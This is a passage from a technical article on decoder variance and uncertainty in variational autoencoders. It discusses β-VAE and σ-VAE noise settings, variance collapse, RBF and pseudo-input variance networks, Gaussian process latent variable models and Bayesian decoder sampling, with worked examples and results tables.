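With α = 3, β = 1 and ν = 4, the two variances are 0.5 and 0.125. However, the decoder receives only samples of z, and the distribution of z depends on ν and β only through β(1 + 1/ν). If ν is 1 and β is 0.625, this quantity is still 1.25 and z has the same distribution, but both variances are 0.3125. Reconstruction therefore cannot be used to distinguish these settings. The prior term in the training objective and any imperfections in training determine the split between the two variances.

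*ELVAE* notes that the model has a variance by definition, but that only data can show whether this variance predicts reliability. The paper tested this by decoding the centre of each image's latent distribution and checking whether a classifier still recognised the result. Uncertainty about the centre barely predicted the failures. Its AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.535 on MNIST and 0.468 on Fashion-MNIST. The posterior variance of a plain VAE did a little better, at 0.563 and 0.525, and that VAE's reconstruction error did best, at 0.645 and 0.617.

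The evidential variance was more useful for predicting which images are fragile. Perturbing each latent code in proportion to this variance changed the classifier's label 1.98 times as often for the most uncertain fifth of images as for the least uncertain fifth on MNIST, and 1.66 times as often on Fashion-MNIST. Much of the difference arose because uncertain images received larger perturbations. When all images in a class received perturbations of the same size, the ratios fell to 1.33 on MNIST and 1.16 on Fashion-MNIST.

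## The decoder's noise variance

Many VAE programs contain no noise variance at all. They train the decoder to minimise the squared error between an image and its reconstruction, plus the KL term. But a squared-error loss is a Gaussian log-likelihood whose variance someone has already chosen. If all D pixels of an image share the noise variance σ², the negative ELBO is, up to a constant,

D log σ + (D/2σ²) · MSE + KL

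where MSE is the mean squared error per pixel. With σ = 1 the first term vanishes and the second becomes half the summed squared error, which is the usual loss. For pixel values between 0 and 1 that is a strange assumption. At a pixel whose mean is 0.5, a Gaussian with σ = 1 puts 62% of its probability on brightnesses below 0 or above 1.

With so much assumed noise, the reconstruction error counts for little against the KL term, and the images lose detail. The common cure is the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a constant β:

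(D/2) · MSE + β · KL

Dividing by β does not move the minimum and gives (D/2β) · MSE + KL, which is the first objective with σ² = β but without the D log σ term. Anyone who tunes β with a unit-variance Gaussian decoder is therefore setting the noise variance by hand, and a β of 0.01 means σ = 0.1. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2021) describe this equivalence in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, but they write it as σ² = β/2, which does not follow from their two objectives. Without the D log σ term, a larger β always lowers the rescaled loss, so people cannot use the loss to choose the best β and have to search for it.

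An implementation can also set β unintentionally. Common implementations average the squared errors over pixels and the KL term over latent coordinates instead of summing them. With 784 pixels and 20 latent coordinates, this is equivalent to setting σ² = 784/(2 × 20) = 19.6, a noise standard deviation of 4.4 for pixels that range from 0 to 1.

### One variance, computed from the error

Keeping D log σ in the loss lets training choose the variance. The derivative with respect to σ is D/σ − D · MSE/σ³, which is zero at

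σ² = MSE

A squared error of 0.01 per pixel thus gives σ = 0.1. For a 784-pixel image, the first two terms of the loss add up to −1,413 nats, compared with +4 at σ = 1. Each pixel's squared error is multiplied by 1/(2σ²), which is 50 instead of 0.5. This factor rises as the reconstructions improve, so the balance between the reconstruction and KL terms adjusts automatically during training.

Rybkin and colleagues call a VAE with a single learned variance a σ-VAE. One version learns σ by gradient descent along with the weights. The other recomputes it from the formula on every batch and keeps a running average for use after training. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the batch estimate had a standard error of about 2% of σ. They compared both versions with the alternatives using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from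 those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Decoder variance | CelebA | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 186.5 | 112.5 | 293.7 |
| β tuned by hand | 61.6 | 27.9 | 103.0 |
| One value, learned by gradient descent | 60.7 | 22.3 | 116.1 |
| One value, from the formula | 60.3 | 27.3 | 101.4 |
| One value per pixel, from a network | 159.3 | 114.7 | 131.0 |

Without any search, the formula matched or slightly beat the hand-tuned β on all three data sets. On SVHN the learned variance corresponded to a β of 0.006, and the best of five hand-picked values was 0.01. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a sensible variance, however it is chosen.

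The paper's title uses the word "calibrated", but a single σ is right only on average. Suppose that a tenth of the pixels lie on stroke edges, where the squared error averages 0.1, and that the decoder reproduces the other pixels exactly. The mean squared error is then 0.01, so σ is 0.1. The 95% intervals contain every other pixel but, with Gaussian errors, only 46% of the edge pixels. Overall coverage is still 94.6%, close to the nominal 95%. A single σ is also the same at every z, so it cannot show when the decoder is far from its training data.

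### When a network predicts the variance

A decoder with a second output, σ²(z), can give edges more noise than background. Kingma and Welling used this design for grey-scale images, but Mattei and Frellsen (2018) proved in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models* that the likelihood of such a model has no upper limit.

A decoder with only one hidden unit is enough to make the likelihood unbounded. It outputs the same training image, x₁, as its mean for every z. Its variance depends on which side of a line through the middle of the latent space z lies. On one side it approaches 1, and on the other it approaches e^(−2α), where α is a weight that training can increase indefinitely. As α grows, the density at x₁ from the second side grows without limit. The first side keeps the log-likelihoods of the other training images above a fixed value, so the total log-likelihood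 goes to infinity. With 784 pixels and α = 5, the small variance is about 0.00005, and the log-likelihood of x₁ is about 3,900 nats higher than under a model with variance 1 everywhere. The resulting generator is useless because every sample is x₁ plus noise.

To see whether this happens in practice, Mattei and Frellsen trained two VAEs on the Frey faces, a set of small pictures of one man's face. The variance was unconstrained in one model and had a floor of 1/16 in the other. The ELBO of the unconstrained model kept climbing while its performance on new images got worse. A floor ξ keeps the log-likelihood of each image finite by capping it at −(D/2) log(2πξ). On this data set, however, the floor worked less well than stopping the unconstrained training once the ELBO reached an upper bound computed from a finite mixture of Gaussians. Decoders for black-and-white pixels do not have the problem,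 because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The estimated variance also depends partly on the minimum the programmer sets. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, its best variance is zero and the network outputs that minimum. Rybkin and colleagues needed a minimum to keep their per-pixel decoders from diverging, and required σ to be at least about half the gap between neighbouring colour values. The samples were still poor, as the last row of the table shows, even though the bound on the log-likelihood was about 1,500 nats better on CIFAR-10 than with the σ-VAE formula. They suggest that training favours the pixels the model can predict almost exactly, which makes the rest of the image worse. A shared σ is less prone to collapse, since it can shrink only when the model reproduces all pixels of all images well.

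#### Collapse on the training points

Mattei and Frellsen's blow-up needs an odd solution that favours one image. Large networks have a more ordinary way to the same end, which Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, describe for networks that predict a mean and a variance from an input. The loss for one data point with residual r (the difference between the observed value and the predicted mean) is ½[log σ² + r²/σ²], and its derivative with respect to σ² is

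(σ² − r²) / (2σ⁴)

Training stops changing the variance when σ² = r². A network with enough weights can fit every training point exactly, including the noise, so r goes to zero and the derivative becomes 1/(2σ²). This is always positive, so gradient descent keeps lowering the variance. The derivative also grows as the variance shrinks, from 50 at σ² = 0.01 to 5,000 at σ² = 0.0001.

A VAE has some protection because the decoder reconstructs each image from a random draw of z, so it cannot fit the image perfectly while q(z|x) has some width. But the encoder can narrow q(z|x), and for high-dimensional data the KL this adds is small relative to the possible gain in reconstruction. Halving the spread of 20 latent coordinates adds at most about 14 nats of KL. If this allows σ to halve too, the reconstruction term improves by D log 2, or 543 nats for 784 pixels.

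### Fitting the variance separately

Some remedies separate the training of the mean and the variance. A common recipe holds σ² constant while the mean learns, then trains both together. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, object to the second stage. A single observation with an unknown mean has no maximum-likelihood variance, because the mean can move onto the observation and the variance can then shrink towards zero. If the mean is known, the estimate exists and equals the squared residual. They therefore alternate between optimising the mean network with the variance fixed and the variance network with the mean fixed.

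Alternating does not help if the mean has already fitted the noise, since the squared residuals on the training data are then too small to learn the variance from. Jordahn and colleagues fit the variance on data that was not used to train the mean network. They train an ordinary network for the mean, freeze it, and attach a small linear model to the activations of each hidden layer. Each linear model turns its layer's activations into a variance, and the method averages the resulting Gaussians, which all share one mean. Using every layer helps when the mean depends on one input and the noise on another, because a network trained only on the mean may discard the second input by its last layer.

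They compared this with four ways of training the mean and variance jointly. The tests were predicting the properties of small molecules (the QM9 data set), predicting the ages of people in photographs, and two tabular data sets. The scores are negative log-likelihoods on test data, so lower is better.

| Quantity predicted | Best joint training | Variance fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule's internal energy at absolute zero | −2.98 | −3.46 |
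| Molecule's polarisability | −1.40 | −1.04 |
| Person's age | 3.32 | 3.25 |
| California house prices | 0.434 | 0.519 |
| Release year of a song | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The new method was best on most of the molecular properties, but not on all tasks. The jointly trained networks also used held-out data, because Jordahn and colleagues multiplied the networks' variances by a constant fitted on it. Without that correction, the joint networks scored extremely poorly. They often ranked the inputs correctly from less to more uncertain, but predicted variances near zero for all of them. Much of the improvement therefore comes from using held-out data, and a small amount is enough. On one molecular energy, the new method needed only 200 held-out points, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, to beat the joint methods.

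The method also worked on UMA and AllScAIP, two very large models that predict the energies of molecules, for which joint training from scratch would have taken too much compute. On UMA, it lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.29 with a constant variance to −1.36, and the calibration error from 0.209 to 0.133. On AllScAIP, it lowered the calibration error from 0.186 to 0.053.

These experiments cast doubt on part of the earlier diagnosis. Jordahn and colleagues trained until the mean stopped improving and did not see the bad means and variances that Detlefsen and colleagues, among others, had blamed on the joint updates. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training too soon, at the point where the likelihood on validation data was best.

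All of this evidence comes from supervised regression, where the input is known. A VAE's decoder takes z as input, and for a held-out image z has to come from the encoder. A variance fitted on held-out images would therefore include the encoder's errors on new data along with the noise. Including these errors helps predict how far a reconstruction will be from a new image, but it distorts the estimate of the noise variance in p(x|z). The amortisation gap suggests that this distortion could be large on difficult data. Held-out images also come from the same distribution as the training images, so they provide almost no information about latent regions where neither set has any points.

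### Where no image is encoded

The ELBO averages over draws of z from q(z|x) for the training images. If the encoder places no image near some z, the decoder's variance there almost never enters the loss, so training does not directly set it. The network still outputs a variance there, which depends on its activation functions, its initial weights and what it learned elsewhere. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) plots the variance of an ordinary decoder over a two-dimensional latent space and shows that it is high in some empty regions and low in others.

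A smoother network would not help. Hauberg illustrates this with two precise temperature readings, one from each pole. A method that interpolates smoothly between them predicts a polar temperature at the equator, which is wrong but understandable given the data. If it also interpolates the uncertainty, it gives that prediction the small variance of the two readings. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption about the mean because neighbouring points usually have similar values, but uncertainty should grow between the readings, and their variances don't indicate that growth.

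#### How large the variance should be

Miani and colleagues argue that the variance away from the training data should be "as large as possible", because this would increase the likelihood of the training data. They support this with a toy mixture of Gaussians with fixed means and weights. During training, the components far from the data widen and the near ones narrow.

The direction is right, but the best variance is finite. Take a latent region whose decoded mean lies at distance r from a training image in D dimensions. As a function of σ², the logarithm of the density that it gives the image is, up to a constant,

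−(D/2) log σ² − r²/(2σ²)

The density that a Gaussian decoder assigns to an image at distance r from its mean is highest when σ² = r²/D, where D is the number of pixels. A larger variance spreads the Gaussian's mass more thinly and lowers the density at the image. With D = 784 and r = 10, a typical order of magnitude for the distance between two MNIST digits, the best variance is 0.13.

| σ² | Log-density at the image, relative to the peak |
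|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3,610 nats |
| 0.13 | 0 |
| 1 | −465 nats |
| 10 | −1,323 nats |

Since r²/D is the mean squared error per pixel between the decoded image and the training image, this is the σ-VAE formula again. With many training images, the best variance is an average of r²/D over them, weighted by how much of each image's density comes from the region in question. In high dimensions, the nearest image usually dominates that average.

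The best variance therefore depends on how far the decoded image is from the data, not on how far z is from the encoded data. If the decoder happens to extrapolate to a near copy of some training digit, the maximum-likelihood variance there is small, however remote the latent point. The variance in a remote region also has almost no effect on the likelihood, even under exact maximum likelihood without an encoder. A region that reconstructs the image with an error of 0.01 per pixel and a matching variance gives it a log-density 998 nats higher than the remote region does at its best. If the two regions have equal prior weight, the remote region adds a fraction of only about e⁻⁹⁹⁸ to the image's likelihood. A large variance far from the data therefore has to come from the design of the model.

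### Building the growth in

Arvanitidis and colleagues replaced the variance network with a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units each respond to the distance between z and a fixed centre. The network outputs the precision, which is one divided by the variance:

1/σ²(z) = Σ wₖ exp(−λₖ‖z − cₖ‖²) + ζ

The weights wₖ are positive and ζ is a small positive constant. The precision is high near a centre cₖ. Far from every centre, the exponentials approach zero and the variance approaches 1/ζ. The encoder and the decoder's mean are trained first, with the variance held constant. Then a clustering algorithm places the centres among the encoded training images, and gradient descent fits the weights.

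The width of each unit is the average distance between its centre and the latent points in its cluster, multiplied by a factor a that the user chooses. The choice of a can change the variance greatly. With one centre of weight 100, an average distance of 1, and ζ = 0.01, the variance is 0.01 at the centre and approaches 100 far away. At distance 4, it is 23 if a = 1 and 0.07 if a = 2. Arvanitidis and colleagues used a = 1 in one experiment and a = 2 in others, and both are reasonable choices.

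To test the design, they trained a VAE on the MNIST digits 0 and 1 and fitted two variance functions to the same decoder mean, one with a standard network and one with 32 RBF units. On the held-out tenth of the images, the average log-likelihood was −68.25 with the standard network and −50.34 with the RBF network. They attribute the gain to the RBF model assigning low density to regions without data, which leaves more for regions with data. This is doubtful because the prior fixes the weight of every latent region, so a wider Gaussian in one region does not make another region's Gaussian any taller. The gain more likely comes from test digits that fall slightly outside the training data, where the standard network was overconfident. The result shows that the RBF variance describes new digits better, but it is weak evidence that the values in empty regions are right.

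Hauberg, a co-inventor of the method, called it a heuristic that seems to work. He took the somewhat arbitrary behaviour of the resulting latent geometry as a sign that the RBF network does not fit the data very well. Detlefsen and colleagues also changed the architecture so that the variance approaches a given value away from the data. With both methods, the user has to choose this value.

#### Training on invented points

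Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, considered such architectures hard to tune. They instead kept an ordinary network and also trained it in regions without data.

Their decoder outputs a distribution over the precision instead of a single value. It is a Gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has two parameters, α(z) and β(z) (not the β of the β-VAE). Averaging a Gaussian over an uncertain precision gives a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its variance is

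(β/α) · α/(α − 1)

For example, with α = 2 and β = 0.02, the first factor is 0.01 and the second doubles it. Segonne and colleagues, following earlier work, call the first factor aleatoric and the second epistemic. A prior on the precision penalises variances that are close to zero or extremely large, which makes collapse less likely.

The invented points, or pseudo-inputs, are latent points on the outskirts of the data. The algorithm starts from points where the encoder has placed training images and gradually moves each one towards lower density. The pseudo-inputs have no corresponding images, so there is no reconstruction error. The loss there only penalizes departures from the prior on the precision, which the user sets to a high level of uncertainty. In a regression example, pseudo-inputs close to the data were enough to give the desired variance much farther out as well. The variance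 network trains after the encoder and the decoder's mean, so the extra term cannot harm the reconstructions.

Compared with a VAE whose decoder predicts a Gaussian variance, the results were mixed.

| | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, Gaussian VAE | 2,216 | 4,305 | 2,931 |
| Log-likelihood, Student-t with pseudo-inputs | 2,350 | 4,133 | 2,669 |
| Sample error, Gaussian VAE | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.154 |
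| Sample error, Student-t with pseudo-inputs | 0.158 | 0.087 | 0.129 |

Sample error is the root mean squared difference between an image and a noisy sample from its reconstruction, so it measures the mean and variance together. It improved on all three data sets, but the log-likelihood was worse on both sets of colour images. Segonne and colleagues attribute this to using one prior for all pixels and colour channels. In regression tests, pseudo-inputs also lowered the likelihood somewhat, which they accepted to get safer estimates. The method needs an estimate of where the data are dense. In a VAE, the encoder supplies one, which in their experience always worked well.

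High variance in the empty regions helps only if the encoder places unfamiliar inputs there. When Segonne and colleagues gave a model trained on clothing images some MNIST digits, the encoder placed them among the clothes, and the decoder produced clothing with ordinary variance. The encoder moved the digits into the regions of high variance only after they refitted it to the digits. Refitting helps a standard VAE less, because its variance does not consistently lead the encoder to move unfamiliar images away from the familiar ones.

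### Why this is not epistemic uncertainty

A decoder's variance should grow with distance from the training data, and for some purposes that is enough. Measuring distances in latent space, for example, requires only this growth, an assumption that *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* states explicitly. But the variance's value does not measure what the model has failed to learn. Far from the data, it is 1/ζ in the RBF network and comes from the prior when pseudo-inputs are used. Changing ζ or the prior changes the stated uncertainty without changing what the model has learned.

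The same holds for the factor α/(α − 1). Training pulls it to the prior's value at the pseudo-inputs, whether or not the data and the architecture would determine the decoder there. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates. But if the training set grows tenfold and the new images fall in the same clusters, the RBF centres and widths hardly change, and neither does the variance between the clusters, although the larger set may determine the decoder's mean there much more precisely.

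The noise in p(x|z) is also independent from pixel to pixel, so a large variance produces static, whereas plausible decoders that disagree about an unfamiliar z produce different whole images. Suppose the three decoders in the earlier example put the mean brightness of every pixel in a 784-pixel image at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. A single decoder with a noise variance of 0.07 matches the total variance of each pixel exactly, but its independent errors mostly cancel when averaged over the image. Its standard deviation for the image's average brightness is therefore 0.009, compared with 0.24 across the three decoders. Representing that disagreement requires a distribution over decoders, such as one from a Laplace approximation of the weight posterior or a Gaussian process.

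## Gaussian process decoders

The linear model x = wz + noise has two sets of unknowns, the weights and the latent variables. Standard training averages over the latent variables and picks the single best setting of the weights. *Probabilistic Non-linear Principal Component Analysis with Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models* (Lawrence, 2005) instead gives the weights a Gaussian prior, averages over them exactly, and searches for the best latent point for each observation. In the linear case, both methods give principal component analysis. But averaging over the weights leaves a model that depends only on how similar the latent points are to one another, so changing the similarity measure gives nonlinear decoders.

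The result is the Gaussian process latent variable model, or GPLVM, whose decoder is a random function. For any set of latent points, the values that the decoder gives to one pixel there follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean is zero if one first subtracts the average image from the data, and a function called the kernel sets the covariances. A common choice is the Gaussian or RBF kernel:

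k(z, z′) = s² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the variance of the decoder's value before conditioning on any data, and the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two latent points must be before their pixel values become unrelated.

### A variance computed from distances

Conditioning this Gaussian on the training images gives the decoder's distribution at a new point z\*. For a single pixel,

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹x

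variance = k(z\*, z\*) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

where K contains the kernel values between all pairs of training points, k those between z\* and each training point, and x the pixel's values in the training images. The first term of the variance is the ignorance before any data, and the second is the amount that the data remove. Adding the noise variance σ² gives the variance of a new observation.

Suppose there is one training image, the kernel variance s² and length scale ℓ are both 1, and the noise variance σ² is 0.01. At distance 1 from the image's latent point, the kernel value is e^(−1/2) = 0.607, so the variance is 1 − 0.607²/1.01 = 0.64.

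| Distance from the training point | Mean | Variance of the function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Far from the data, the mean returns to the average image and the variance to s². A second image at the same latent point would halve the variance there, to 0.005, but at a point a distance of 1 away it would lower the variance only from 0.636 to 0.634. If the second image were instead placed so that this point lay midway between the two images, the variance at the point would fall to 0.36. The variance therefore shrinks where data accumulate, as epistemic uncertainty should.

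In a GPLVM, training fits s², ℓ and σ² to the data, and the formula then gives the variance everywhere. A variance network has no such formula, and in the RBF network of Arvanitidis and colleagues the user sets the variance far from the data. Gaussian process decoders are also attractive for measuring distances in latent space because their variance grows smoothly away from the data.

The variance depends on the pixel values x only through the fitted parameters and latent points. Lawrence used one kernel for all pixels, so they all have the same variance at a given z. This let him show the uncertainty as shading on the latent plane, but it makes a background pixel that is black in every image as uncertain as one on the edge of a stroke. The standard model also treats the pixels as independent functions of z. Far from the data, a draw from the decoder varies smoothly with z, but the image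 at any one z is random noise, so the model does not capture the disagreement over whole images that separately trained neural decoders can have.

### Averaging over the latent points as well

Lawrence's version keeps a single best z for each observation, so it has no counterpart to the spread of q(z|x). Training is also slow, because each step inverts an N × N matrix. This takes a number of operations proportional to N³, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ for the 60,000 training images of MNIST.

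Titsias and Lawrence (2010), in *Bayesian Gaussian Process Latent Variable Model*, found a way to average approximately over the latent points. The exact integral is unavailable because the latent points appear inside the matrix inverse. They added a small number M of inducing points, extra locations in latent space, and treated the decoder's values u at those locations as further unknowns. Given u, the formula for conditioning a Gaussian predicts the decoder's values everywhere else. The only matrix to invert is then M × M, and it contains the inducing locations instead of the latent points. The remaining step is to average kernel values over a Gaussian q(z) for each image, which has a closed form for the Gaussian kernel. The result is a lower bound on log p(x), like the ELBO of a VAE. The number of operations needed to compute it grows as N·M², or about 2.5 × 10⁸ for MNIST with 64 inducing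 points.

Averaging over z reduced overfitting. Titsias and Lawrence trained on 1,000 of the Frey faces and predicted a randomly hidden half of the pixels in each of the other 965. The older model had a mean absolute error of 9.7 with 5 latent dimensions and 19.7 with 30. The Bayesian model had an error of 7.4 with 30 dimensions. It had a separate length scale for each latent dimension, so training could switch off a dimension by making its length scale very large. On simulated measurements of oil flow in a pipeline, training switched off 7 of 10 dimensions. According to *Atlas Gaussian processes on restricted domains and point clouds* (2025), the Bayesian version works better on small data sets, but its extra parameters can make it hard for training to converge.

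### Scaling to large data sets

Titsias and Lawrence solved for the best distribution over u in closed form. This tied all the observations together, so every training step needed the whole data set. Lalchand, Ravuri and Lawrence (2022), in *Generalised GPLVM with Stochastic Variational Inference*, studied a form of the bound that allows training on small batches. It keeps an explicit Gaussian over u, which training improves gradually, and the rest of the bound is a sum over observations. Adding an encoder network, as in a VAE, removes the need to store a separate q(z) for each observation.

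The largest applications have been in biology, where each observation is the activity of thousands of genes in one cell. *Modelling Technical and Biological Effects in scRNA-seq data with Scalable GPLVMs* (2022) describes a model fitted to more than 600,000 cells from a COVID-19 study. Zhao, Lalchand and colleagues (*Scalable Amortized GPLVMs for Single Cell Transcriptomics Data*, 2024) used 100,000 cells and 5,000 genes from the same kind of data and separated the cell types about as well as scVI, a leading VAE for such data. They needed a noise model suited to counts, because switching back to Gaussian noise removed any visible separation between cell types in simulated data.

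Moreno-Muñoz, Feldager and Hauberg (2022) dropped inducing points in *Revisiting Active Sets for Gaussian Process Decoders*, suspecting that they are hard to train because they move at the same time as the latent points. Their method randomly splits each batch into an active set of, for example, 400 images and a remainder. It computes the exact likelihood of the active set, predicts each remaining image from that set, and draws a new split at the next step. The method scaled to nearly a million observations.

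In *Preventing Model Collapse in Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) replaced the kernel with a sum of products of sines and cosines at random frequencies, and fitted the frequency distribution to the data. The method can approximate any kernel that depends only on the difference between two latent points. Both groups compared their models with VAEs by classifying each image according to its nearest neighbour in latent space.

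| Data | New method | VAE | Bayesian GPLVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues) | 63% | 54% | 18% |
| Fashion-MNIST (Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues) | 63% | 58% | 24% |
| MNIST, reduced (Li and colleagues) | 80% | 64% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, reduced (Li and colleagues) | 29% | 27% | 27% |

Training difficulties probably explain much of the Bayesian GPLVM's low scores in the first two rows, since the same kind of model did far better in Li and colleagues' experiments. All of these figures measure how well the latent space groups similar images. They do not measure whether the decoder's variance is correct, although that variance is the main reason to use a Gaussian process.

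### How approximations distort the variance

Each shortcut changes the variance formula. With the kernel from the earlier example and a single inducing point, the approximate variance at distance 1 from that point cannot fall below 1 − e^(−1) = 0.63, no matter how many images are there. Predicting from an active set of 400 images also makes the variance too large, because it ignores the rest of the data.

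Approximating a Gaussian process with random frequencies can underestimate uncertainty, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. A decoder made of 100 sines and cosines has 100 unknown coefficients per pixel. Once thousands of images have determined them, the variance can become small everywhere, even far from any image.

The Bayesian GPLVM also underestimates the variance because it treats the latent points and the decoder as independent. Suppose the data don't determine whether the decoder draws a certain 7 at z = 1.0 or z = 1.1. The latent point of that image should be 1.0 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. An approximation that samples the latent point and the decoder independently will often pair z = 1.0 with a decoder that draws the 7 at 1.1, which makes the reconstruction worse. Training reduces these mismatches by narrowing both distributions, just as it narrows a factorised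 Gaussian when two latent coordinates are correlated.

*Amortized Structured Stochastic Variational Inference for Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models* (Tretiakov, Filippi and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. Its method draws several versions of u and gives each one to the encoder along with the image, so q(z) can differ between plausible decoders. The paper compares this method with the same model under the independence assumption on the oil data, gene activity in mouse cells, and subsets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 1,500 images per class. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals on test data and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower for distributions that are both narrow and accurate.

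| Test data | Coverage, independent | Coverage, dependent | CRPS, independent | CRPS, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil flow | 98.6% | 97.1% | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Mouse cells | 94.8% | 95.9% | 0.357 | 0.256 |
| MNIST | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0.102 | 0.099 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.2% | 93.3% | 0.089 | 0.086 |

The scores improved on all four data sets, by about a third on the oil data and 3% on the images. Coverage hardly changed on the images and stayed below 95%. Importance weighting, which tightens the training bound but adds no explicit dependence, did about as well on the two small data sets.

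These intervals describe reconstructions of test data that resemble the training data, and they include the fitted noise variance, which can compensate for a decoder variance that is too small. Evidence about empty regions comes from plots along single latent coordinates, where the new method's variance rises much sooner outside the data. The exact posterior is unknown, so the plots show that the variance changed in the expected direction, but not whether it is now the right size. The method also needs more memory and training time. On the oil data, 32 draws of u raised peak memory use from 29 to 599 megabytes, and training took 1.7 times as long.

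### Kernels, images and fitted parameters

Whether the variance returns to a high level far from the data depends on the kernel. Lawrence also used a kernel derived from a neural network with infinitely many hidden units. Functions under this kernel tend to keep their value outside the data instead of falling to zero. With his starting parameters and a noise variance of 0.01, a single data point at z = 1 still lowers the variance by 29% at points arbitrarily far away in the same direction.

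An unsuitable kernel can also distort the latent space. When Li and colleagues generated data from an S-shaped curve using a kernel with a periodic part, their model with a flexible kernel recovered the curve better than models with a Gaussian kernel. They also found that fixing σ² too high makes the latent points collapse to zero, as in the linear VAE. On MNIST, learning σ² prevented this collapse from every starting value they tried, whereas the starting value still mattered in the neural VAEs of Lucas and colleagues.

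Photographs remain difficult for Gaussian process decoders. On CIFAR-10, 29% accuracy is only slightly better than the 27% that Li and colleagues got from principal component analysis, and guessing would give 10%. A model with a standard kernel compares latent points only by distance and treats every pixel as a separate function, so it cannot apply what it learns about an edge in one part of an image to other parts. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues suggested convolutional Gaussian processes and more flexible noise models as remedies. Tretiakov and colleagues found their reconstructions hard to distinguish by eye from the older method's, and concluded that other parts of the model must improve before it becomes a good image generator.

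Even the Bayesian GPLVM usually uses point estimates for its kernel parameters. In the example with one image, the variance at distance 1 is 0.23 if ℓ = 2, 0.64 if ℓ = 1 and 0.98 if ℓ = 0.5. If all three length scales were equally plausible, averaging over them would give a variance of 0.71, which includes the spread of their means. Using only ℓ = 2 would give about a third of that. With thousands of images the data constrain ℓ much better, but the variance between clusters still depends on assuming that one length scale suits the whole latent space.

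Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) reduce one of these weaknesses, the distortion that comes from treating the decoder and the latent points as independent. Their model still uses a Gaussian kernel with fitted length scales, 32 or 64 inducing points, and a q(z) that has no correlations between latent coordinates for any given decoder.

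## Uncertainty about the decoder's weights

A Gaussian process decoder averages over its weights exactly. For a neural decoder, the integral over the weight posterior has no closed form, so the usual approach is to sample several plausible decoders, decode the same z with each, and measure how much their images differ.

A decoder with two weights shows how this disagreement should behave. Suppose the mean brightness of one pixel is a + bz, the noise variance is 0.01, and the latent points of 100 training images have mean 0 and variance 1. With a nearly flat prior, a and b each have a posterior variance of 0.01/100 = 0.0001 and are uncorrelated, so the variance of the pixel's mean is 0.0001(1 + z²). This is 0.0001 in the middle of the data, 0.001 at z = 3 and about 0.01 at z = 10. With 1,000 images, these variances are ten times smaller. The variance grows away from the data and shrinks as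 data accumulate, without the user having to choose a value for the empty regions.

If the images form two clusters, however, at z = −1 and z = 1, the variance of a straight line is lowest halfway between them, where there are no data. A neural decoder, unlike a line, can bend in the gap, so decoders sampled from its weight posterior should differ more there.

Strictly, only the decoder's weights have a posterior, because p(x) does not depend on the encoder. Some methods sample encoders anyway.

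### Sampling decoders during training

Ordinary training moves the weights downhill until they settle. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or SGHMC, gives the weights momentum and adds random noise to each step, so that they keep wandering among plausible settings and spend more time at the more probable ones. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato used it to build a Bayesian VAE. The sampler needs the gradient of

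U(θ) = −Σ log p(x|θ) − log p(θ)

because the weight posterior is proportional to exp(−U). The first term contains the intractable log p(x|θ), so they replaced it with the ELBO. The samples therefore share the ELBO's preference for decoders with simple latent posteriors, which Yacoby and colleagues found at its maximum. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato discarded the first pass over the data and stored one decoder after each later pass. One variant of the model has a single encoder, trained in the usual way, and another samples encoders too.

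They used the stored decoders to recognise unfamiliar images. For each image x, they computed the density under every decoder, divided these densities by their sum to get weights w, and took

D = 1 / Σ w²

With three decoders, D is 3 if they all give the image the same density. If their log-densities are −100, −102 and −110, the weights are 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0, and D is 1.27. A low D means that adding the image to the training set would change the posterior over the decoder's weights a good deal, which suggests that the image is unlike those already there. The table compares this score's AUROC with that of a single VAE's density.

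| Training data and unfamiliar data | Density, one VAE | Disagreement, one encoder | Disagreement, sampled encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.557 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| Eight clothing classes, the other two | 0.565 | 0.693 | 0.683 |

Sampling the encoders made little difference. It helped slightly when the two data sets were very different and hurt slightly when both contained clothing.

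Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also scored latent points directly, by decoding each point and averaging D over the decoded images. This score beat two simpler ones, one based on the distance from where the prior puts most of its mass and the other on the density of the encoded training images. But the test points came from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100, compared with 1 for the prior, so nearly all of them were remote. The points labelled "familiar" were the half whose decoded images caused the least disagreement among five clothing classifiers. The result shows that the score can rank remote points, but it is weak evidence of how the score behaves near the border between familiar and unfamiliar regions.

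#### Averaging the densities does not help

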